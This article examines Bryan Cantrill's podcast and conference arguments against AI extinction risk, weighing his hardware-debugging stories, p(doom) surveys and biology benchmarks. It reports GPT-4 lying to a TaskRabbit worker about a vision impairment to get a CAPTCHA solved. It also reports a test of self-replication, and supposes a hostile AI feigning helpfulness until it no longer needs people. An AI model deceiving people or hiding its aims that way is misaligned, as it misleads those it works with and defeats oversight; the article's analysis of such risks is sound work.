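# Bryan Cantrill on AI doomerism and large language models on the Oxide and Friends podcast

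## The podcast, its hosts and its episodes on AI

*Oxide and Friends* is a weekly podcast about computing, begun in 2021, from Oxide Computer Company, a maker of data center servers in Emeryville, California. Its hosts are Bryan Cantrill, who co-founded the company and is its chief technology officer, and his colleague Adam Leventhal. Since 2023 Cantrill has argued on the show that there is no good reason to fear that AI will wipe out humanity. He also describes himself as bullish on AI as a tool for engineers. He and Leventhal argued against this fear at greatest length in *Okay, Doomer*, a 71-minute episode dated 26 June 2023 (Cantrill and Leventhal, 2023).

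### The hosts

Cantrill and Leventhal first worked together at Sun Microsystems, a maker of workstations and servers that Oracle bought in 2010. With Mike Shapiro they wrote DTrace, a tool that lets engineers watch what a running operating system is doing without stopping it. The code went into Sun's Solaris operating system in September 2003, and the hosts marked the anniversary with an episode called "DTrace at 20", listed in Oxide and Friends' *All Episodes*. Cantrill left Sun in 2010 for Joyent, a cloud computing company that Samsung later acquired, and Oxide followed in 2019.

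Oxide sells complete racks of servers to organizations that run their own data centers. It buys processors from AMD but designs the server boards, network switch and low-level software itself. Its servers do not use a BIOS, the start-up code that originated in personal computers and is used in other servers. The rack went on general sale in October 2023. When the hosts recorded "Okay, Doomer", they had just spent several years on bring-up, the stage at which engineers first power on new hardware and debug it until it works. Oxide raised $445 million in October 2026 to increase production, according to *Oxide Computer raises $445M to step up data center rack production* (Deutscher, 2026).

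This history gives the two men authority on how hard it is to get a new computer working, and much of "Okay, Doomer" relies on that authority. They have less authority on how AI models learn or how fast they are improving, because neither host made his career in machine learning.

### How the show works

The hosts talk live on Discord, a chat service, on most Mondays at 5 p.m. Pacific time, and Oxide releases the recordings as a podcast. Until late 2022 they used Twitter Spaces, Twitter's live audio feature. Oxide lists the episode of 29 November 2022, about leaving Twitter, as the first on Discord. Most episodes last between one and two hours. Listeners comment in a text chat while the hosts speak, and anyone who raises a hand may get a chance to speak. The discussion is informal, with long digressions and many jokes, so telling a considered claim from an offhand remark takes some care.

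The transcript of "Okay, Doomer" is a good guide to what Cantrill and Leventhal argued but a weaker guide to their exact words, because speech recognition software produced it. The software garbles names and terms. Liron Shapira, whose posts prompted the episode, appears as "Liran Shapiro" and "Leron", the "Vingean singularity" (after the novelist Vernor Vinge) as the "Bingian Singularity", and "AI doomerist" once as "AID Emeritus". The software also splits sentences between the speakers when they talk over each other, and it identifies them only by number. Speaker 2 is Cantrill, since he calls the other man Adam and recalls that an article alarmed his mother because he worked for Sun. Speaker 1 is Leventhal.

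### The terms of the argument

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write prose and code. In 2023, the hosts had in mind OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. People who discuss it often give their p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A p(doom) is a belief rather than a measurement, and two people with the same evidence can give very different numbers.

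Many accounts of how extinction might happen involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In these accounts, superintelligence usually arises through self-improvement, in which an AI designs better AI, or better computers for itself, and the improved system repeats the process.

"AI doomerism" is Cantrill's dismissive name for the view that AI is likely, or likely enough to worry about, to wipe out humanity. Its meaning varies somewhat. Cantrill gave a talk on the subject, *Intelligence is not Enough* (Cantrill, 2023), in October 2023 at Monktoberfest, a conference run by the analyst firm RedMonk. The talk's published description refers to the idea that AI is "inevitably fated" to present an existential risk. Few of the people the hosts criticize believe this. In "Okay, Doomer", Cantrill himself describes the doomers as calling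 extinction a low-probability event, and jokes that he will therefore sign up for a low-probability army reserve to fight the machines. An argument that extinction is not inevitable does not rebut someone with a p(doom) of 10%, who already expects humanity to survive.

### The episodes

Only a handful of the show's thirty-odd episodes in the 2023 season were about AI, but by 2026 it had become a regular topic. Podnews' *Podcasts with Adam Leventhal* lists 17 episodes from January to July 2026, about half of them on AI, judging by their titles. The main AI episodes since 2023 are listed below. Dates are release dates unless marked as recording dates.

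| Date | Episode | Guests and subject |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 (recorded) | Does a GPT future need software engineers? | Josh Clulow, Keith Adams, Ashley Williams: GPT-4 and programming |
| 26 June 2023 | Okay, Doomer | Hosts only: the case against fear of extinction |
| 28 November 2023 | OpenAI's Boardroom Brawl | Steve Tuck, Chuck McManis: the crisis at OpenAI |
| 15 January 2024 (recorded) | Open Source LLMs | Simon Willison: whether to regulate them |
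| 27 March 2024, and a second visit that year | Adversarial Machine Learning | Nicholas Carlini: attacks on AI models; on the second visit, LLMs in practice |
| 6 January 2025 (recorded) | Predictions 2025 | Simon Willison: forecasts for one, three and six years |
| Early 2025 | AI Disruption: DeepSeek and Cerebras | A Chinese AI lab and an American AI chip maker |
| 2 June 2025 | AI Discourse | Steve Klabnik: how people argue about AI |
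| 17 October 2025 | AI in Higher Education | Michael Littman: AI at universities |
| 8 January 2026 | Predictions 2026!! | Simon Willison, Steve Klabnik, Ian Grunert: forecasts |
| January or February 2026 | Engineering Rigor in the LLM Age | Careful engineering with LLMs |
| January or February 2026 | Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future | Grady Booch: the history and prospects of the field |
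| 12 February 2026 | Shell Game | Evan Ratliff: his podcast about AI agents |
| Spring 2026 | Are LLMs Insufficiently Lazy? | The quality of code that LLMs write |
| 10 May 2026 | AI in Computer Science Education | Teaching programming |
| Mid-2026 | This Old Repo | Restoring the game BattleTris with LLMs |
| 27 July 2026 (recorded) | The Open Weight Revolution | Simon Willison: models that anyone can download and run |

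The first of these episodes set the tone for most of the rest. In *Does a GPT future need software engineers?* (Cantrill and Leventhal, 2023), the hosts discussed aspiring programmers' worry that GPT-4 had ruined their prospects, and favored the view that people and GPT had a bright future working together. Listeners in the live chat were more divided. Some reported getting code that looked right but was wrong, while others had found the model useful for reviewing code. One wanted to discuss a passage in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 about a test of whether a program built on the model could make money and set up copies of itself, given a cloud computing service to run on, a little money and an account for access to a language model. A listener had therefore raised the question of what an AI might do by itself three months before the hosts devoted an episode to it.

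Several guests return, especially Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about LLMs. Willison recalls in *11 posts tagged “oxide”* that the January 2024 episode was a reply to an op-ed that called for regulating open source LLMs as "uniquely dangerous". Klabnik, a colleague of the hosts at Oxide, came on after his blog post about the quality of debate over AI drew angry replies. Cantrill and Leventhal's stated aim in *AI Discourse with Steve Klabnik* was to "de-polarize" the discussion a little. Carlini, a computer security researcher, and Booch, one of the designers of the UML notation for diagramming software, each brought long experience in their fields.

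None of these guests is known for arguing that AI is likely to kill everyone. The hosts invited listeners on stage during "Okay, Doomer", but the transcript has only two speakers, and they agree with each other. This is a weakness in a show that values debugging, because nobody was there to point out where the speakers had misdescribed the doomers' case, or to answer when Cantrill asked how exactly an AI would kill everyone.

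The annual predictions episodes are a partial corrective, since the hosts review their old forecasts in public. The custom comes from the Solaris kernel group at Sun. By January 2023 Cantrill had already predicted that the term "artificial intelligence" would die out, a forecast that now looks wrong. In January 2026 he predicted that within three years the leading AI companies would treat artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work, as "already done", and would no longer have superintelligence as a goal. Klabnik's six-year forecast was that AI would not have caused the total collapse of economic and governmental systems.

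Willison joined the podcast again on 27 July 2026, at the end of what he called a "wild week" of news about open-weight models and accidental cyberattacks (Willison, 2026). The episode returned to the dangers of AI, including biological weapons. In September, Cantrill published a blog post, "The contagion of fear", in reply to a former Anthropic employee who had written that many researchers at the company believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Willison quotes the post at length in *13 posts tagged “bryan-cantrill”*. At Monktoberfest 2026, Cantrill gave a talk titled *Execution in the Kingdom of Agents* (Cantrill, 2026), about abstraction and complexity in software built with AI agents.

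### How "Okay, Doomer" came about

Cantrill had not meant to make the episode. He had hoped that one optimistic discussion of GPT-4 would let the show avoid the doomers entirely, but he admitted on air that he had misjudged his resolve.

Twitter wore it down. Cantrill followed Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who had spent about two years ridiculing web3, the attempt to rebuild internet services on blockchains and cryptocurrency. Both hosts thought web3 was mostly hype and enjoyed his posts; Leventhal calls him "our hero". But Shapira was also deeply worried about AI, and that June he quoted a statement by Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video streaming site Twitch. (Five months later Shear was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, during the crisis that the show covered in November.) Shear described a version of self-improvement in which an AI that had mastered programming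 would go on to master chip design, power distribution, materials science and whatever else it needed to build a better computer for itself. The hosts also read out a line about the destruction of "all value in the light cone", the light cone being everything that a signal from Earth could ever reach.

Until then, warnings about AI had annoyed Cantrill because they were so vague. He complained that it is easy to spread fear of something abstract and hard to argue against claims about a magical machine. Shear had named specific steps, and some of them were part of Oxide's daily work, so the hosts could discuss his claim from experience.

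Cantrill thought the subject was suddenly everywhere because the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published an essay a few weeks earlier, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which dismissed the fear of extinction. The hosts disagreed with Andreessen about crypto, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was a leading backer of web3. Now he was on their side about AI, and the man they admired was against them. Leventhal had hoped that "skeptics were skeptics" and said that he was hurt. The hosts were surprised because they had regarded AI doomerism, like web3, as something that sensible technologists see through. Leventhal compared his reading for the episode to an education in flat-earth theory.

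They did not want Andreessen as an ally either. Cantrill found the essay "not very good". In Cantrill's reading, Andreessen dismissed AI ethics and AI safety along with the fear of extinction, as though everyone could go ahead at full speed without bad consequences. Cantrill called this a false dichotomy and asked whether there wasn't some "moderate middle".

Later in the episode, after a listener brought up Timnit Gebru, known for her research on bias in AI, Leventhal said that discrimination by AI models and their enormous energy use were more immediate problems than killer robots. Cantrill worried about a bank that lets an LLM turn down a loan and cannot tell the applicant why. Leventhal added that when a model does give reasons, they sometimes contradict its decision. Cantrill thought the best comparison for AI was the internet, whose dangers few people foresaw and which he believed had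 helped bring about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He was unsure what new regulation could do, and wanted governments to enforce the laws they already had.

On that last point he was closer to Andreessen than he acknowledged. Andreessen accepts in his essay that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI, and his first answer is that existing laws already forbid most of what they would do. The hosts disagree more sharply with Andreessen about bias and other harms to society, which they take seriously and he largely dismisses.

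The complaint about a missing middle is weaker against people who worry about extinction. They can worry about loan decisions too, and plenty of people who took the risk of extinction seriously in 2023 were neither certain of doom nor opposed to AI. Less than a month before the episode, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who were both building AI at the time, had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

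## The argument from building computers

Emmett Shear's self-improving AI would have to build a computer, and Oxide had just built one. More than once its engineers had faced a fault that they thought would finish the company. Cantrill and Leventhal turned that experience into an argument against extinction risk. They never set it out in order, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. To destroy humanity, or to keep improving itself, an AI must build new things in the physical world.
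2. New hardware fails in ways that no documentation predicts.
3. Getting past those failures takes hands, and it takes qualities other than intelligence.
4. People would sabotage a hostile machine.

Cantrill had lost patience with probabilities and wanted the doomers to name the mechanism by which everyone dies. He ruled out existing nuclear weapons because an AI that launched them would be "piggybacking on someone else's doomsday device", which he called cheating. In his Monktoberfest talk that October, he ruled them out again, but for the more sober reason that serious people have thought about the dangers of nuclear weapons for as long as they have existed.

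The hosts' case for expecting failure starts from the fact that one small error can stop a digital system from working. A finished laptop is robust, but during much of its design a single defect could have made it useless. Cantrill gives an example from software, from the day before he and his colleagues were due to add DTrace to Solaris. Leventhal had deleted one line too many while removing an older tracing tool, a change of about 10,000 lines. That line started the first disk operation on a few old machines, which now failed before anyone could attach a debugger. Cantrill suspected his own riskier changes, and the team found the mistake only by rereading the code.

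Buyers never see any of this, and computer makers seldom talk about it. Cantrill compares the public to people who watch a magician pull a coin from behind someone's ear and conclude that ears are a good source of coins.

### The processor that kept resetting

The failure Cantrill retells most often happened during bring-up of Oxide's first server board. A processor stays in a state called reset until its power supply is ready, then starts running instructions. Oxide's processor, AMD's Milan, did not leave reset. The engineers followed the documented power-on sequence, but the chip did nothing for 1.25 seconds and then began the sequence again.

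The engineers suspected the power. AMD makes a test device, the SDLE, that plugs into the socket in place of the processor, requests a series of voltages and measures what arrives. Its measurements showed that the power was good. The engineers improved the power anyway, and the processor still reset. They then tried experiments they did not expect to work, such as running a tiny wire to ground from a pin their design left unconnected. None of these helped. Weeks passed, and Cantrill thought the company was dead.

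Eventually an engineer examined the messages between the processor and its voltage regulator, a chip made by Renesas. When the processor requested a certain voltage, say 0.9 volts, the regulator supplied exactly that. The regulator should then have sent a confirmation, but a bug in its firmware (the software built into the chip) meant that it never did. The processor waited for the confirmation, timed out and started over. AMD's device had missed the problem because it measured the voltage but did not check for the confirmation. Renesas supplied corrected firmware, and the processor started.

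This episode is good evidence that reading data sheets is not enough to build a computer. The regulator did not do what its documentation said, and the official test tool was falsely reassuring. The episode is weaker evidence that something other than intelligence solved the problem. The desperate experiments all failed, and the team found the fault through careful reasoning, by comparing the messages the protocol required with the messages on the wire and noticing that one was missing.

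When Cantrill retold the story in a December 2025 interview, *The history of servers, the cloud, and what's next*, he added that once Oxide had found the bug, its contact at Renesas said the engineers should have got in touch much sooner. An earlier email, which an AI could send without hands, might have saved them weeks.

### From the podcast to the talk

Two more hardware failures appear in both the episode and the talk. Oxide's network card, from the manufacturer Chelsio, also refused to leave reset, though every signal measured within its specification. The engineers took a working card and removed parts from it until it broke in the same way. This led them to a resistor that tells the card which clock to use. Oxide had fitted a 1,000-ohm resistor, as the documentation advised, but that was too weak to override a circuit inside the chip, and the card needed 499 ohms. (The talk's transcript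 has 2,000 ohms, but the slides and the episode both give 1,000.)

The other case concerns the "shark fin", a small board that connects drives to the server. When a new version arrived, none of the drives worked. The design had barely changed, so several engineers assumed they were to blame. Someone at the factory had loaded the wrong reel of parts into the assembly machine, which fitted every board with an inverter, a component that flips a signal, instead of an AND gate, which combines two signals. According to the slides, Oxide's team found the problem by physically inspecting the board. The diagnosis took about 80 minutes, and Oxide's manufacturer helped rework about 1,200 boards in 96 hours. Cantrill asked on the podcast how an AI would debug a mistake that a human had made on a loading dock.

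The talk describes two more failures. The network card sometimes started with some of its data lanes missing, and the engineers found that it needed its reset signal twice. According to Chelsio, nobody had noticed in 19 years, because the BIOS in ordinary servers happened to send it twice. Oxide had removed the BIOS, so its servers didn't send the second signal.

The second new case began with occasional data corruption when Oxide installed its operating system. The engineers added checksums, which reveal whether data has changed, and found corruption everywhere. Like other modern processors, the one Oxide used runs some instructions before it is certain they are needed. While doing this, it used an address mapping left over from an early stage of start-up and stored it for later use. As a result, the operating system copied incoming data to the wrong place in memory. The breakthrough came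 when someone less expert in the area asked whether some of the addresses looked similar.

On the podcast, Cantrill said that the regulator bug demanded rigor, ingenuity, creativity and, above all, desperation. He compared Oxide's position to the Second World War, when a threat to survival led to radar, jet engines and the atomic bomb within a few years. Desperate people, he argued, focus completely and will try ideas they would otherwise dismiss. He also recalled a disk that ran far slower than the 47 identical disks beside it. A colleague suggested going to look at it, which Cantrill thought was a stupid idea, but when they pulled out the drive, they found that its screws had shaken loose.

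In the talk, Cantrill still mentions desperation, but only occasionally. His official list is now resilience, teamwork, rigor, optimism and curiosity, which he ties to the values Oxide uses in hiring. He says nobody would choose engineers by exam results alone. Nielsen's *Notes from Bryan Cantrill’s “Intelligence is not Enough”* quotes him asking whether anyone is talking about "super collaboration or super teamwork". Curiosity and rigor appear in both versions. Teamwork matters more in the talk, where the corruption bug illustrates it well.

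The conclusion also became stronger between June and October. In June, the hosts predicted that AI was not on a path to building computers, and said that useful automatic analysis of their trickiest software bugs did not feel imminent. By October, Cantrill was saying that computer programs lack willpower, desire and drive, and therefore "cannot engineer autonomously". Five hardware and software failures at one company cannot establish this claim about what programs are. They show what people needed to fix these faults, but no AI tried to fix them.

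In *Andreessen's Folly*, a talk at the trading firm Jane Street, Cantrill uses three low-level Oxide bugs to argue for a quite different conclusion, that people who are serious about software should make their own hardware. Such stories support that conclusion better. The faulty regulator firmware, for instance, was among the few pieces of firmware in the machine that Oxide had not written.

### Shapira's reply

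Liron Shapira, whose posts had provoked the episode, replied to the talk on his own podcast, *Doom Debates*, on 31 January 2025. In *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, Shapira (2025) takes Cantrill to claim that engineering in the physical world is too complex for any AI to do better than teams of human engineers, and that success depends on teamwork, character and resilience. Shapira writes, "I completely disagree." In the 65-minute reply, he discusses Oxide's engineering problems for about ten minutes, then teamwork and the human attributes Cantrill values for about nine, before turning to what AI could do in engineering.

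In the December 2025 interview, Cantrill recalled that a "prominent doomer" had made a reaction video, which his daughter, then about 11, found hilarious. He does not name the man, but The Pixel Pioneers' *The history of servers, the cloud, and what's next* (2025), a repost of the interview's show notes, links to Shapira's video. Cantrill complained that Shapira had fast-forwarded through the technical examples, which were the main substance of the talk. The ten minutes spent on the case study are enough for Shapira to have both skipped material and commented on it. The complaint is fair to a point, since a reply to an argument built on examples should address them.

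People who worry about superintelligence often say they don't need to specify a mechanism, just as a chess spectator can be confident that a far stronger player will win without knowing which moves the player will make. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a step-by-step plan. It is less convincing about bring-up, the work of getting new hardware running, because in chess the rules are known and the pieces always work. Oxide's engineers lost weeks because a part did not behave as its maker said it would, and a superintelligence would still have to discover such faults.

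### Whether curiosity is part of intelligence

Much of the disagreement is over what "intelligence" means. Cantrill mostly uses the word for what an exam measures, and he says that building a board is not an IQ test. He is plainly right that intelligence in that sense is not enough to build one. People who fear superintelligence use the word more broadly, to include the ability to find out why a processor will not start. An AI that lacked the rigor to check its assumptions, or never followed up an odd result, would be bad at that and so would not count as superintelligent.

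Most of the qualities on Cantrill's list can be understood by how they help someone debugging. Curiosity helps them pick out the anomaly that deserves attention. Desperation, in his own account, makes people "more amenable to new ideas". A program could be set to try unlikely ideas after the likely ones fail, without needing to feel desperate. The colleague who asked the naive question about addresses helped because they came to the problem fresh, and a second copy of an AI model that has not seen the first one's reasoning can do the same. Cantrill takes it as given that AI models lack these abilities. These examples don't prove that the models have them to the degree that hardware work demands, but they do mean that the question should be tested.

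He has since offered a better version of the argument. In the 2025 interview he agreed with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), that LLMs do not have goals. Cantrill said that neither a prompt nor guessing the next word is a goal, whereas the founders and staff of a startup share the goal of surviving together. If he is right, this is evidence against the idea that an LLM would set out to kill anyone, but weaker evidence against the idea that an LLM could build a computer. A system that keeps working on an assigned problem until the board boots has done the engineering, whether or not it wanted anything.

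### Hands, hired and robotic

Cantrill told the Monktoberfest audience that his daughter likes to point out that AI "has no arms or legs", and that this is a serious limitation if it wants to kill all humans. The podcast hosts quickly dismissed the obvious reply that an AI could get people to do the manual work. Cantrill said he didn't really buy the idea of an AI convincing people. In response to the suggestion that someone could give an AI a credit card and let it order circuit boards online, he said this might work for a simple board with two or four layers, but not for a big one.

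Oxide's own history weakens his argument. The company paid a manufacturer to assemble its boards and to rework 1,200 of them in a hurry, and it relied on Renesas to fix the regulator. Hardware companies routinely pay others to do physical work. Before the episode, it had also begun to look possible that a model could persuade people to act for it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The task was far smaller than running a factory, but the worker provided the vision that the model lacked.

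Cantrill proposed a better experiment. He imagined doing bring-up on ChatGPT's instructions, and Leventhal pictured the model sending engineers off to clip resistors and solder wires. Cantrill thought this would be entertaining for perhaps 30 minutes, until it became clear that they were getting nowhere. Because engineers would do the physical work, any failure would come from the AI's poor judgment, so the experiment would test how good AI models are at debugging. Code changes fixed three of the five failures in the talk (the regulator's firmware, the second reset and the stale address mapping), and only the resistor and the shark fin boards needed soldering.

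The remark about arms and legs was already not literally true when Cantrill repeated it. In SayCan, a 2022 Google research project, a language model directed a wheeled robot with one arm. When asked to help with a spilled drink, for example, the model rated how useful each of the robot's learned skills would be as the next step. A second program estimated whether the robot could carry out each skill from where it stood, and the robot performed the one with the best combined score. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics and showed a robot using it to fold origami. The model is built on the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 and controls a robot's movements directly.

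So AI models can control robot bodies, but neither project attempted anything like bring-up, in which someone has to solder tiny wires to a board without knowing what is wrong with it. The work also requires reliability, since a job with 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success and no second try, would succeed less than half the time. Cantrill's point that one wrong part can disable a whole board applies fully to robots, though a robot that can check its work and try again would do better.

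One version of his argument doesn't depend on AI lacking limbs or human character. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* holds that AI models lack both the tacit knowledge people carry in their heads and knowledge of physical properties that video does not reveal, because neither is in their data. The article contrasts this with the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence soon and proposes deploying robots to collect the data. Oxide's experience supports the article on one point. The regulator's data sheet was wrong about the chip, so no amount of thought about the data sheet would have exposed the bug, and somebody had to take measurements. A cleverer engineer might have needed fewer measurements, but would still have needed some. This is a reason to expect self-improvement through new hardware to be slow, perhaps much slower than Shear's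 list of skills implies, but not to think it impossible.

### Whether catastrophe needs new hardware

The argument is weakest in its starting assumption, that an AI must build computers to improve itself. An AI can improve itself by designing better training methods or better software for existing computers, neither of which requires building hardware. It also doesn't have to make its own computers while companies are eager to build them for it. Shear's version of self-improvement relied on chip design and materials science, so the hosts could fairly object to it on those grounds, but refuting it would not rule out the other ways an AI could improve itself.

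The rule against nuclear weapons has a similar flaw as a way to estimate extinction risk, because an old weapon can kill people just as a new one can. The reason Cantrill gave in the talk is better, since governments do guard these weapons closely and a nuclear war might well leave survivors. But the experts he defers to spent most of the atomic age worrying about human enemies and accidents, and people disagree about whether their precautions would hold against a very capable AI.

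Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, makes his own case in three steps: "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, people will fail to align the first such systems (to give them the goals their makers intend), and even with aligned systems the eventual balance of power would be lethal. None of these steps includes the claim that an AI must secretly build a computer. Hardware difficulties could delay superintelligence, and might limit what a hostile system could do once alignment had failed, but Cantrill would have to show that they do.

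People may also build the dangerous hardware themselves and hand it over to AI systems. Rodriguez (2025) interviewed the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours about a future in which a handful of superintelligent systems effectively control everything, including robot armies and the information that people see. In that future, human engineers could have done much of the early bring-up of the hardware, with the teamwork and curiosity that Cantrill admires.

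### Sabotage

Cantrill and Leventhal plainly enjoyed planning the resistance to a hostile AI. The AI would depend on parts, firmware and data sheets, and saboteurs could exploit each of them. It would also need private keys, the secret numbers that let a machine verify that its firmware is genuine. Oxide keeps its most important keys in a bank's safe deposit box, and Cantrill looked forward to infiltrating the ceremony at which the robots generated theirs. He thought 15-year-old boys would make excellent recruits. In the talk he again imagined humanity united against a computer program, but then set the idea aside without basing any argument on it.

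Cantrill's jokes make a serious point, which is that an AI that declared war on humanity today would rely on its enemies for electricity, spare parts and repairs, and would probably lose. But an AI able to plan would see this too, and would have good reason to seem helpful until it no longer needed people. They could sabotage it only if they knew it was hostile and agreed on what to do about it. They could also help it unknowingly, just as the workers who reworked 1,200 shark fin boards in four days did not need to know what the boards were for.

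On visits to Samsung's campus in Silicon Valley, Cantrill met a security robot, a cone on wheels, which followed him to his car and chirped at him. He badly wanted to run it over. He said he didn't, partly because it was clearly loaded with cameras and he would never have got away with it.

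## Fear, probabilities and expertise

Besides his hardware stories, which are about what an AI could build, Cantrill objects to the way people reason about extinction. He thinks the doomers are repeating an old mistake, their numbers have no basis, they can't say how everyone would die, and they claim authority in fields they don't know. Most of these objections date from 2023, but the complaint about authority became his main theme in September 2026, when a resignation from Anthropic drew wide public attention to extinction risk.

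### Earlier apocalypses

Cantrill and Leventhal began "Okay, Doomer" by discussing Heaven's Gate, the cult whose members killed themselves in 1997 because they believed a spacecraft was following the comet Hale-Bopp. The doomers' writing had reminded Leventhal of the cult. Cantrill countered with the Leonid meteor storm of 1833, which was so spectacular that it set off a religious revival. He saw apocalyptic thinking as part of being human and admitted that he had done some himself.

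His closest comparisons are with fears about technology. One is Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Another is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun, published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy feared genetic engineering, robotics and molecular nanotechnology, the idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule. If such machines could copy themselves, they might turn everything into "gray goo". Cantrill calls the essay unhinged and points out that it quotes the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, at length. He was once excited by nanotechnology and is embarrassed that he read a whole book about it before noticing that nobody had built any of it.

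Cantrill attributes these failures to prophets forgetting that people adapt. He recalls a university economics lecturer introducing *ceteris paribus*, the assumption that everything else stays the same, which one student refused to accept. Cantrill was annoyed at first, then decided that the student was right and, more or less, that he would study computer science instead. He says the doomers make the lecturer's assumption when they imagine the machines changing while people carry on as before.

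Y2K is an awkward example for him. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and programmers worked for years to fix old code. People did adapt, but because others had warned them. His own lapse into apocalyptic thinking is awkward too. He had expected the American housing bubble to burst about five years before it did, and Leventhal called this a great prediction. By the fourth year, the prediction must have looked like another false alarm.

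Nanotechnology is a better comparison. In 2023, superintelligence was as hypothetical as gray goo, and in both cases the danger came from a machine that improves or copies itself without limit. But LLMs already existed and were improving quickly, whereas nanotechnology had no working equivalent. Past false alarms are a reason to start from a low estimate and ask for specific evidence. They can't be used to predict what the evidence about AI will be, and no record compiled by humans could include a prediction of human extinction that came true.

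### What a p(doom) measures

In "Okay, Doomer", Cantrill complained about a statistic he remembered as half of AI researchers giving a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity. He said people hear this and "do the numbers", concluding that even on a conservative view the chance must be 1%, and he rejected that inference. In his Monktoberfest talk, he similarly asked where a *New York Times* reporter's p(doom) of 5% came from.

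The statistic comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17%, replied. It asked some of them for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 162 people who answered this question was 10%, so the "half of AI researchers" were about 81 people. The question also covered futures in which humans survive but permanently lose power.

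Other respondents answered a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%. This is odd, because the broader event includes the narrower one and so can't be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many answers were rough guesses between 5% and 10%.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The medians for the two questions were again 5% and 10%. The averages were higher, at about 16% and 19%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

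The calculation that Cantrill rejects can be done correctly. If half of a group says 10% and the other half says zero, the average is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5%. That is the lowest average consistent with the statistic as he remembered it, because the average rises if anyone in the second half says more than zero. But he is right that averaging opinions doesn't turn them into a measurement. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI extinctions to count.

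Listeners can check the forecasts in the show's annual predictions episodes, but nobody can build a track record on extinction. The nearest substitute is to ask people with good records on other questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in a 2022 tournament. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, gave 0.38%. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

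A gap that wide supports Cantrill's objection to treating a p(doom) as a finding. But he ended "Okay, Doomer" by declaring humanity safe, which amounts to a p(doom) close to zero. He has no better method for reaching that number than the reporter had for reaching 5%.

### Asking for a biologist

Cantrill would much rather discuss how AI is supposed to kill people. In the talk, he ruled out nuclear weapons and said that this left the doomers with a novel bioweapon and, to his dismay, molecular nanotechnology. He recommended the published debate on nanotechnology between Eric Drexler, who popularized the idea, and the chemist Richard Smalley, who argued that it could not work as Drexler described. He also recommended *Biohazard*, a book about the Soviet Union's bioweapons program, and said that making a new bioweapon is a lot harder than people think. He conceded that he couldn't really speak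 to either subject.

He returned to bioweapons in the July 2026 episode with Willison. Willison said Kimi K3, released that week, had shown that open-weight models could compete with the best proprietary ones. This made the question of bioweapons more practical, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. They also discussed public letters supporting open-weight models, Soviet research on the Marburg virus, and a prediction that the Pope would comment on open models before the end of the year.

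Cantrill starts to raise doubts about bioweapons around 52 minutes into the episode. Five minutes later he asks, "can we please have a biologist weigh in on this?" (transcribed in Willison, 2026). He would also accept someone with experience of bioweapons. The subject bothers him because it "leaves so much to the imagination", and people then fill the gaps with fear.

Biologists had joined the debate by then. In 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Expert virologists answered about 22% correctly, even though they could search the internet and got questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The result is some evidence against the argument that AI can't debug the physical world.

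Answering such questions is still very different from doing the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices in a real laboratory were randomly assigned to work with AI models or with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is the best evidence for Cantrill's side, and it came from the kind of experiment he had proposed for bring-up, in which people do the physical work with a model advising them. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Because it tested mid-2025 models with novices, the trial is also weak evidence about what a 2026 model could do for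 a trained biologist.

Anthropic has become more worried as its models have improved. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* recounts that in 2025 the company said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons capable of mass casualties. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its risk threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, according to the model's system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

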